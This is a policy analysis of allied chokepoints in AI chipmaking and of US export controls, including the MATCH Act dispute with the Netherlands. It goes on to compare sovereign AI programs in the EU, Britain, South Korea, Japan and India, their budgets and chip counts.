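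## Allied control of chipmaking equipment

While the UAE can switch off only the compute on its own territory, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have leverage over compute everywhere, because almost every advanced AI chip needs their machines, materials, memory or factories. Several steps in making these chips are chokepoints, where so few companies can do the work that one of them could halt production.

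### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Japanese companies make most advanced photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the coating machines.

A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, typically at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and also makes most DUV machines. ASML (2026) reports selling 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025.

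ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers, and a few of them are as hard to replace as ASML itself. The German company Zeiss is its only source of optics. According to longform.social, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly because the supply of Zeiss optics limits how many machines ASML can build. A powerful laser from Trumpf, another German company, turns tiny droplets of metal into hot plasma, which emits EUV light. An ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the complete light source.

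The chip factory repeats the printing many times and uses other machines, many of them American, to deposit and etch material between rounds. Japan's Lasertec makes the equipment that checks EUV masks, the plates that carry the pattern. TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors and does most of the packaging, which joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron is the only other large supplier.

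| Step | Main supplier | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Coating machines, photoresist, mask inspection | Japanese companies | Most of the advanced market |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| EUV optics | Zeiss (Germany) | ASML's only supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | More than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, according to *AI 2027* |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | South Korea was projected to make over 60% of all memory chips by 2025 |
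| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Nearly all advanced AI chips first go through packaging in Taiwan |

### How American law reaches foreign machines

American export controls cover many goods that no American company makes. American officials can claim authority over a foreign machine because it contains American parts, though they normally ignore a small share of American content. They can also use the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain foreign goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Under this rule, a Dutch machine with no American parts could still need an American licence.

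The United States first tried persuasion. American officials began lobbying the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from exporting EUV lithography machines to China, according to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, and in 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require export licences for the more advanced DUV machines, and Japan placed export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

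In October 2023 the United States went beyond what the Dutch had agreed to and restricted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with licensing offices in both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained authority over licensing both models by copying the relevant American wording into its own rules, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* describes.

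Three months later, the United States extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The United States exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls. South Korea got no exemption, and the memory controls mainly affected its companies.

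All of these powers can only block sales. An American regulation can forbid ASML to sell a machine to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, but it can't require ASML to sell one to TSMC or Intel. If an ally wanted to withhold equipment from the American side, Washington would have to rely on threats or inducements.

### The Dutch say no

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would bar most remaining sales of DUV machines to China. According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, allies would have 150 days to show progress before the Commerce Department imposed the controls on their companies itself. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee text from later that month, gives them 240 days and allows one extension of up to 60. The text covers any foreign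 product with "more than zero percent" of controlled American content. It also covers products containing chips presumed to come from American technology, which nearly all modern machines contain.

The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November. It called the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable and asked for case-by-case licensing instead, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher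 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The two-player model assumes that allied suppliers do what Washington wants, and this dispute is the best test of that assumption so far. The Dutch refusal didn't stop Congress, and there is little reason to think it softened the terms. The biggest concession would let toolmakers service their machines in China's advanced chip factories if they get a licence, where the original bill banned servicing outright. That change and the longer deadline were already in the House text in April, seven months before the formal rejection. Under that text, officials would also presume denial of servicing requests, as they would for exports, so the concession may be worth little.

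A better test would come if the bill passed and the Dutch government ignored the 240-day deadline. If the bill were signed in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in August 2027, when the takeoff in *AI 2027* is well under way.

### A monopoly the Netherlands can't use freely

Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, argues that ASML's monopoly gives Europe a chokepoint it isn't free to use. ASML earned less than 1% of its revenue in Europe in 2025. It depends on American customers and components, which would be harder for the Netherlands to replace than Dutch consent would be for the United States. EU law also leaves export controls to national governments, and Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time.

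Casteels is persuasive about sales to China. Even if the Dutch softened their controls, ASML's machines would still contain American parts and the company would still need an American licence. It is therefore doubtful that the balance of leverage would shift "overnight", as Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* suggests it would. In July 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and said that it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. Under that level of American scrutiny, ASML is unlikely to ship an EUV machine to China openly.

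His argument is weaker for sales to the American side. Washington could stop the San Diego division from sending light sources to the Netherlands, but ASML would then have no EUV machines for TSMC, Samsung or Intel, which would hurt American AI companies as well as the Dutch. The United States can use ASML's dependence on American components to block exports to China with little harm to itself, but that dependence gives it little leverage in a dispute over its own supply.

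China, which doesn't depend on American protection, used its own chokepoint in December 2024, when it answered new American controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Holland & Knight (2024). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China has since issued decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could soon be unable to follow American law without breaking Chinese law.

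### How quickly a refusal would take effect

Even a government that is free to refuse has to do so early enough. Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 700 EUV machines by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If half of their capacity went to AI, these machines could make chips for 390–430 gigawatts of data centers between 2026 and 2031, not much more than the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts. A long halt in ASML's deliveries would therefore slow the growth of compute by the end of the decade.

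A halt would not affect the machines already in factories, though. heise online's *Lithography systems* says that chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after a machine is delivered. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about nine months, from March to December 2027, so every chip that a laboratory could install during the takeoff would come from a machine that ASML had delivered before it started.

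Refusing to service machines would have an effect sooner. In 2025, ASML earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its revenue, from maintenance and upgrades. It isn't clear how fast output would fall without this work. IO+ says that yields (the share of usable chips) at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source.

In a more drastic case, output would fall by 5% every month, to 63% of its original level after nine months, 54% after a year and 29% after two years. Chips already in data centers would keep running. The table applies these losses to a nine-month takeoff. It sets the world's compute at 1 when the refusal begins and assumes that steady monthly deliveries would otherwise triple it in a year, as happened in 2025. It also assumes that a chip takes four months to get from the lithography machine to a working server. These figures are illustrative rather than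 a forecast.

| What suppliers refuse | Output of chip factories after nine months | World compute after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.50 |
| New lithography machines | 100% | 2.50 |
| Servicing of existing machines | 63% | 2.38 |
| Delivery of finished AI chips | Not relevant | 1.00 |

The servicing halt leaves the world with 5% less compute than it would have had. If research speed is proportional to compute, the laboratories lose about four days. Without the four-month lag they would lose two and a half weeks, still far too little for China to close a gap of three to six months. A halt in finished chips leaves the world with 60% less compute.

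The table suggests that a short race mainly strengthens suppliers near the end of the production process. Taiwan could stop deliveries at once. South Korea could do nearly as much by withholding HBM, because packaging would slow as soon as TSMC's stock ran low, and Micron could fill only part of the gap. Withholding Japan's coating machines would take effect as slowly as withholding ASML's machines, but factories use up photoresist every day, so a refusal to supply it would take effect when stocks ran out.

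Writers on this subject mention the Netherlands more than any other country. It could hold a veto in a race that lasts several years, but it would have little influence in a nine-month takeoff unless ASML could use its remote connection to switch off customers' machines. A shutdown would take effect as fast as a Taiwanese embargo, but no customer would trust ASML's machines again.

### How long the chokepoint will last

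China is trying to make the Dutch machines unnecessary. In July 2026 it began limited production of its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was also developing an EUV machine, though he didn't say when it would be ready.

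China's visible progress on EUV is modest. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a device that Langdao Silex displayed at a trade fair without switching it on. The company claims an output of 15 watts. Early machines in one of ASML's production series had 125–150 watts, and Langdao probably measured its output at a point in the system where the reading is higher. The company expects to take another three to five years to bring the light source to market, and it would then still need a supplier for the optics and the rest of the machine.

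For now, Chinese chipmakers expose each wafer several times on DUV machines to print finer patterns than a single exposure can. They bought more than $13 billion worth of these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and by one estimate they have at least 340. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40% of the advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%, and quotes an analyst at the broker Bernstein who thinks Chinese companies can't shrink their circuits any further with these tools. Huawei disagrees, at least in public. It says a technique called Logic Folding, which shortens the paths that signals take, will help it match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

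The AI Futures Project thinks tighter allied controls would slow China's progress towards making its own chips. It expects China to make significant numbers of them in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but perhaps not to become independent until the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. Hindustan Times argues that a ban on equipment sales to China would mainly push Chinese factories towards local toolmakers, whose share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A ban would also reduce the revenue that Western toolmakers use to fund research. China still provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

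The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese companies can gain a large share of the market in simpler tools long before China can build an EUV machine. Under either view, the MATCH Act would matter little in a race that ends in 2028. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would matter most in the 2030s. A servicing ban would have an effect sooner, but even if output fell by 5% a month, a Chinese factory would lose only about a fifth of its total output over the first nine months.

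### Could allies use this leverage against the United States?

Some European writers want to use the chokepoints for purposes other than containing China. Chatham House recommends specialization as one way for a middle power to gain influence. The country would make itself indispensable in one or two parts of the AI supply chain, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade their products for guaranteed long-term access to frontier models or compute. Chatham House cites ASML and TSMC as examples but acknowledges that nobody knows which companies will hold such positions in the 2030s.

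In the hopeful epilogue to the Europe 2031 scenario, Europe's share of the world's compute reaches 15% in 2031, three times its share in the main forecast. About nine percentage points of this come from the American share, partly because Europe uses its supply-chain position to obtain more American chips. The same factories would make the chips either way, so Europe would be bargaining over where they go.

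Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) acknowledges that the United States and its allies depend on each other but says that allies shouldn't treat their positions as "instruments of pressure". It predicts that Washington would retaliate even against a carefully worded plan for more independence. The United States could put new conditions on licences for AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its semiconductor tariff powers or exploit its allies' need for military protection. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* says that American companies provide two-thirds of the EU's cloud services and describes European fears that Washington might disable F-35 fighters or stop sharing intelligence.

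The calculation above strengthens this objection. Losing cloud services or intelligence would hurt the Netherlands within days, while withholding lithography machines would take more than a year to reduce anyone's supply of chips. A Dutch government would probably have to back down long before American companies noticed a shortage.

A Dutch embargo against the United States would also have to cover Taiwan and South Korea, because American AI companies get most of their processors from Taiwan and much of their memory from South Korea. American customers bought only 12% of ASML's tools in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Taiwan and South Korea bought another 47%. ASML would have few customers left outside China, which bought 33% and already faces controls on what it can buy. Europe's own data centers would also run short of the chips made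 in Taiwan and South Korea.

Substitution is a smaller worry, at least at first, because the United States has no EUV maker that could replace ASML. Over ten years or so it could matter a great deal, because the first embargo would give Washington, and probably Tokyo, a strong reason to pay for a competitor. The Netherlands might then lose its leverage after using it once.

Critics most often object that the allies are disunited, but disunity matters here for a different reason than in most alliances. ASML could eventually halt the production of advanced chips without anyone's help, like the essential suppliers in the Shapley example. The Dutch, however, would need other governments to help bear any retaliation, and there is little sign that they would. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, though the EU joined only after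 France had opposed it. Tokyo and Seoul also rely on American troops. *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doubts that any region controls enough of the supply chain to direct outcomes by allocating chips. He has an interest in discouraging governments from trying, but the events of 2026 support his view.

A less risky course is to ask for something in return for cooperation that Washington wants anyway. American officials would rather have Dutch and Japanese controls than impose their own, because allied governments can inspect their companies and punish violations at home. The US House of Representatives' text requires them to report on what additional incentives allies would need. The Hague could ask for guaranteed deliveries of AI chips, or for early access to frontier models, in return for controls that would reduce ASML's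 sales in China. It couldn't ask for very much, because Washington can use the foreign direct product rule instead and won't offer more than avoiding the rule is worth to it.

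## Sovereign AI programs in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

Allies can secure access to advanced AI by bargaining over chipmaking equipment or by depending less on the United States. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India all spend public money on sovereign AI, meaning chips, data centers or models that a state could keep using if its foreign suppliers withdrew.

### Four degrees of sovereignty

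Governments use the word "sovereign" for projects that would fare very differently in a dispute with a supplier. The table separates four degrees.

| Degree | What the state keeps if foreign suppliers withdraw | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept at home | Its records, under its own law | The foreign model that processed them |
| Chips at home | Computers that can run any model whose weights it has | New chips, spare parts and software updates |
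| A domestically trained model | The weights, and staff who can improve them | New chips for training later versions |
| Independence from foreign chips | The ability to replace and add hardware | Little, if it also makes the factory equipment |

A program can achieve one degree of sovereignty without reaching the next. A European ministry may store its files in Frankfurt but process them with an American model. If the American company withdrew its service, the ministry would keep the files but lose the model. Britain has a public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, but the government has not funded a large national model to run on it. South Korean companies have trained several large models, but on American chips.

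People disagree about what counts as a domestically trained model. Seoul Shinmun reports that a team led by Naver Cloud faced a dispute over originality in South Korea's national competition because its model used a Chinese one. The distinction hardly matters for a country that only wants a fallback, since nobody can withdraw weights it has already downloaded. It matters more for a country that wants to build the next version without waiting for a Chinese company to release a new model.

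Sovereign AI programs can also seem more independent of foreign chips than they are. Upstage, one of the Korean finalists, has worked with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. This helped Upstage in the judging, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. But FuriosaAI's chips are used to run finished models rather than to train large ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

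In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring sovereignty with two percentages: the share of a nation's AI compute that it controls itself, and the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own. They compare AI to air power, where a country that buys fighter jets it can't design or build always depends on a foreign partner, no matter how many jets it has. They pair the percentages with a measure of total capability, because a country with a hundred domestic chips and no others would score 100 percent on compute.

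Both measures describe a single point in time. A country with American chips in a government data center controls them today, and they would keep working under an embargo. But the world's stock of compute is growing so fast that, without new chips, the country's share would shrink by about two-thirds within a year. The country could still run services such as hospital software, but it could not keep up in a race to AGI.

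### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion. Brookings notes that €20 billion of this was for gigafactories, very large data centers for training and running AI models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's supercomputers, opened the formal call for bids in July 2026. Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), describes up to seven sites that would sell computing time to researchers, companies and public authorities. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total, slightly more than the UAE's reported allowance for a single year.

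Agence Europe reports that each of the four smaller sites can open with 25,000 chips, as many as Europe's most powerful AI site has now, and doesn't have to reach 75,000 until a second phase.

The headline investment is €30 billion, of which €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors. Open Future reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives first-phase funding limits that add up to the same amount, with €100 million for each of the four smaller sites and €200 million for each of the three larger ones. A further €4 billion for the second phase depends on the EU budget from 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on. National governments are expected to match the EU's contribution. Because the public money buys computing time rather than construction, the EU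 will probably spend little of it before the sites open.

Even the full €30 billion (about $35 billion) may not be enough for 600,000 chips. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, as a GB300 does, they would need 1.2 gigawatts. The Wall Street Journal reported that servers and infrastructure cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt, which would bring the total to about $60 billion. At that price, private investors would have to pay much more than the Commission's minimum, or the sites would have to use cheaper hardware.

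The program has also slipped repeatedly. The Commission once planned to select the sites by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Bids under the 2026 call were due on 12 November, but Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that none had arrived by 22 October. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures. The deadline for the larger sites moved to 3 December and then, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, to 30 December.

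Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO in November that the delay was very regrettable and that she hoped to start the projects within a year. Operators must open a site within 18 months of signing a contract, so a consortium that signs in late 2027 could open its site as late as spring 2029.

The chips will come from the United States. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can get hardware. Infobae reports that the Commission presents this as part of the EU's trade deal with Washington. A gigafactory would therefore be located in Europe but still depend on foreign chips.

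The program also doesn't pay for a European frontier model. Developing one has fallen mainly to Mistral AI, a private company in Paris. Brookings reports that Mistral still develops models but has expanded into renting out European compute and hosting other companies' models. It relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. As Mistral becomes more of a European cloud company, it competes less with OpenAI, though selling computing capacity may well be the sounder business.

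Britain runs its own effort outside the gigafactory program. In January 2025 the government promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and it later gave a new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, largely to back British companies. More unusually, Britain has the AI Security Institute. Ministers may learn more about the state of the race from it than they would from a mediocre national model, though it doesn't make Britain independent of anyone.

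### South Korea's competition

South Korea has made the most visible progress. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies can adapt to many tasks. The aim was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*. Five teams entered. The government supplies them with chips and data and eliminates teams in rounds.

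The second round ended in August 2026, when LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the start-up Motif Technologies was cut despite strong results on global benchmarks. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and user ratings for 25, and Motif did worse on usability. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* reports that Motif 3 had the highest benchmark score of the four models. Eliminating it is defensible if the goal is software that ministries and factories will use, but odd if the goal is to reach the frontier.

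Each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the next round. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) values this at 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won (about $90 million) for all three. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 B200s would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months. That is less than a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Schwab and colleagues use as the cut-off for a frontier developer, so a team would need a good deal of its own compute to reach it.

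The government has concluded that this isn't enough. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, said the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April 2026. The competition will still pick two winners in mid-February 2027 (조, 2026, *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*), but a separate and much larger program will then try to build a frontier model. Seoul Shinmun reports that officials are leaning towards having several firms develop the model through a joint company, and that start-ups worry about being crowded out.

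The proposed budget for the frontier program was 4.7 trillion won. It included 3.85 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It allots 4.6 trillion won to chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026), so the plan seems to have passed almost unchanged.

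South Korea's chip budget is strangely large, at about $290,000 per chip. At the cost per megawatt of Humain's recent financing deal, 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would cost about $0.9 billion, less than a third of that budget. The budget may also cover buildings and several years of operation, or South Korea may end up with more chips than it has announced.

Even if a Vera Rubin chip were no faster than a GB300, 10,000 of them would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. South Korea could then have a frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' definition, in which case it would no longer be a middle power. The cluster would still be small by the standards of the race. If each chip did the work of ten H100s, the cluster would equal 100,000 H100s, or 3–5% of what OpenAI probably used at the end of 2025.

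South Korea's chip order from Nvidia is bigger than the government's own program. EconoTimes' *South Korea's Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026) traces the plan to 2025 and says it covers public and private projects. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver are among the buyers. If all 260,000 were GB300-class chips, they would equal about 650,000 H100s, nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

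South Korea's government wants 50,000 of the country's new Nvidia chips to serve public purposes. It is buying 35,000 directly and arranging the other 15,000 through a national computing center. Báo Mới's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc* reports that the government had received about 21,000 of the directly purchased chips by November 2026, with the rest due in early 2027. The first 10,000 had been installed by early November, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026).

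These programs depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. The next day South Korea's science ministry met the company, and the minister announced that the country's GPU order still stood, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) reports.

### Japan's bet on robots, and SoftBank's on OpenAI

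Japan has chosen a narrower goal. Its main state-backed project, Noetra, is developing models for robots and industrial machines. These models must interpret images, sound and movement as well as text. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organizations have invested in Noetra, and that participants in its research include Sony, Honda, NEC and SoftBank. For fiscal 2026, the trade ministry budgeted about ¥390 billion ($2.5 billion) for domestic models, data and AI in machines, including projects other than Noetra.

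Noetra's planned cluster would have about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, almost three times as many as South Korea's frontier program has announced. Based on the power use Humain reports for Vera Rubin systems, the cluster would need roughly 90 megawatts, a tenth of what Colossus 2 had in June. Noetra plans to finish a model that handles many kinds of input around fiscal 2028 and one for acting in the physical world around fiscal 2030. Japanese factories hold data on how machines behave that American AI companies can't easily collect, so the project might lead in AI for the physical world without coming near the frontier in general-purpose AI. Its main competitor would be China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

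Japan is also trying to establish a domestic maker of advanced chips, which South Korea already has in Samsung. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is building a factory in Hokkaido, using technology developed with IBM. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it by spring 2025. In July 2025, Rapidus made its first working transistors with a 2-nanometre process, and it aims for mass production in 2027. It is still far from reliably producing large AI processors, for which it would also need high-bandwidth memory and customers with chip designs. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan could replace TSMC's part in the supply chain for some chips, but would still depend on EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML and on American technology.

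The largest Japanese investment in AI has gone to OpenAI, an American frontier AI developer. In 2025 SoftBank, a private technology investor, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned for other investors to provide about $10 billion of it. SoftBank completed the investment that December, bringing its stake to around 11%. Its own share of about $30 billion is roughly twelve times what Japan's trade ministry budgeted for domestic models and related work in fiscal 2026.

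SoftBank's stake gives Japan very little control over OpenAI. A minority shareholder has no right to the model weights, and the Japanese government doesn't run SoftBank. Tokyo could make future investments abroad harder, but OpenAI has found other investors easily enough so far. The stake's main effect on the race is to help OpenAI buy compute sooner, which makes SoftBank a contributor to the American side. Japan would become a swing state only if OpenAI needed money that nobody else would provide.

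### India's mission

India's program serves the most people on the smallest budget. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years for computing, data, start-ups and models. By the end of 2025 it offered researchers and companies about 38,000 chips at subsidized prices. The chips are in India but belong to private cloud companies, so the government has paid for access to them rather than for a national cluster.

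The mission supports several model builders, including Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. The model is much smaller than LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion. But Sarvam concentrates on Indian languages and speech, where a smaller model trained on the right data can be more useful than a larger foreign one.

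Spending has lagged far behind the announcement. In February 2026 the Indian government cut its estimate of the mission's spending in the fiscal year then ending from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore (about $110 million) for the next. At ₹1,000 crore a year, the mission would take about a decade to spend its five-year budget.

### What has been announced and what is in place

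| Program | Announced | Budgeted | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion, two-thirds of it private | About €1 billion from the EU; national governments are expected to match it | No site selected (December 2026) |
| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips, mostly for companies | 9.4 trillion won ($7.1 billion) for the science ministry's AI work in 2027 | About 21,000 chips bought by the government (November 2026) |
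| Japan | 27,500 Nvidia chips for Noetra | About ¥390 billion ($2.5 billion) for models, data and AI in machines, fiscal 2026 | Noetra's cluster still planned (September 2026) |
| India | ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years | ₹1,000 crore ($110 million), fiscal 2026–27 | About 38,000 privately owned chips (end of 2025) |

Amazon plans $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, or about $600 million a day. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the South Korean science ministry's whole AI budget in 12 days and Japan's in four. The firm EU money for the gigafactories, plus an equal amount from national governments, also equals four days of Amazon's spending, though it is spread over more than one year. India's annual AI budget equals less than five hours. These comparisons exaggerate the gap in AI spending because some of Amazon's money goes to warehouses and delivery, but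 the gap is still large.

### How far behind the frontier?

The most useful measure for comparing models across countries is the Intelligence Index, for which the company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from around the world. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* (이) gives the scores that the South Korean government presented on 18 August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and South Korea's Motif 3 scored 47. South Korea ranked third by country, so the best Chinese model must have scored more than 47. All four Korean models scored at least 31 and beat the main European and Canadian models.

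OhmyNews adds that only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40. The best models from Britain, Japan and India must therefore have been at least 23 points behind the leader. A general index is the right test for a race to AGI, though it is a harsh one for Japan and India, whose programs concentrate on robots and Indian languages respectively.

In January the best American model had 51 points and the best Korean one had 32. The gap has since shrunk from 19 points to 16, which seems to conflict with Ryu's remark that it has grown since April. It may have narrowed in the spring and widened afterwards, or he may have meant abilities the index doesn't measure. The latest Korean score is Motif 3's, so the three teams still in the competition are more than 16 points behind. A Korean model would have needed about 60 points to reach 95% of Opus 5's score.

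The best Korean model in August scored four points lower than the best American model had in January, so it was more than seven months behind, if the index stayed comparable. In *AI 2027*, China is three to six months behind the United States. Critics suspected that some Korean teams had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorization, 안 reports.

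### Is the spending symbolic?

Besides the small sums, sceptics can point to governments' tendency to spread funding across many places, when a frontier model needs it in one. The Commission expected four or five proposals for gigafactories and received 77, for 60 locations, according to ECO. Under the call, sites are expected in at least seven countries, and a single gigafactory can be split between several countries. This helps universities and small companies across Europe but is poorly suited to one very large training run.

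A second objection is that a government could spend billions to stop depending on OpenAI and end up depending on Nvidia instead. Every program covered here that aims to train large models plans to do so on American chips, for which Washington can refuse an export licence. The subtitle of *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Nvidia as the winner from South Korea's spending.

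Chinese companies also give away models that score about as well as the best Korean models, or better. Brookings concludes that this weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, and recommends adapting foreign open models where a country can do so cheaply and securely.

Defenders have a good answer to this last point, which is that free models may not stay free. Kan and colleagues note that licences are becoming more restrictive. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering that model. Kan and colleagues also think that OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models. A country that has only downloaded models would then be stuck with the last free version, while one with experienced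 researchers could build on it.

Secure government use is a narrower but convincing argument for sovereign AI. OhmyNews reports that Korean ministries and companies already use the competition's models on government networks, in research budget reviews and in chipmaking. Running a Chinese open model on domestic hardware would also keep the data at home, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and be sure that they contain no hidden behavior. That risk is acceptable for most office work but probably not for military planning.

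A fallback also costs much less than competing in the race. South Korea plans to offer a chatbot based on Korean models to the whole population, with a budget of 250 billion won (about $190 million). An official quoted by 서 says this will pay for renting about 2,000 B200 chips and serve up to ten million people a day. Even if the service needs five times as many chips, the government has already received more than that. Its support for model building has also been modest. The current round provides 120 billion won, which Amazon spends in less than four hours, though the companies have added their own money.

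Bargaining power is the hardest benefit to assess. A customer with a decent alternative can refuse a bad offer, so the extra price and conditions an American supplier can impose are limited by how much more its model is worth to that customer. For translating documents, the difference may already be close to nothing, and a Korean ministry can bargain hard. For automated AI research or cyber defense, a 16-point difference on the index could be worth a great deal, and a national model gives little protection. A national model also doesn't help in negotiations over chips, because the country has no alternative there.

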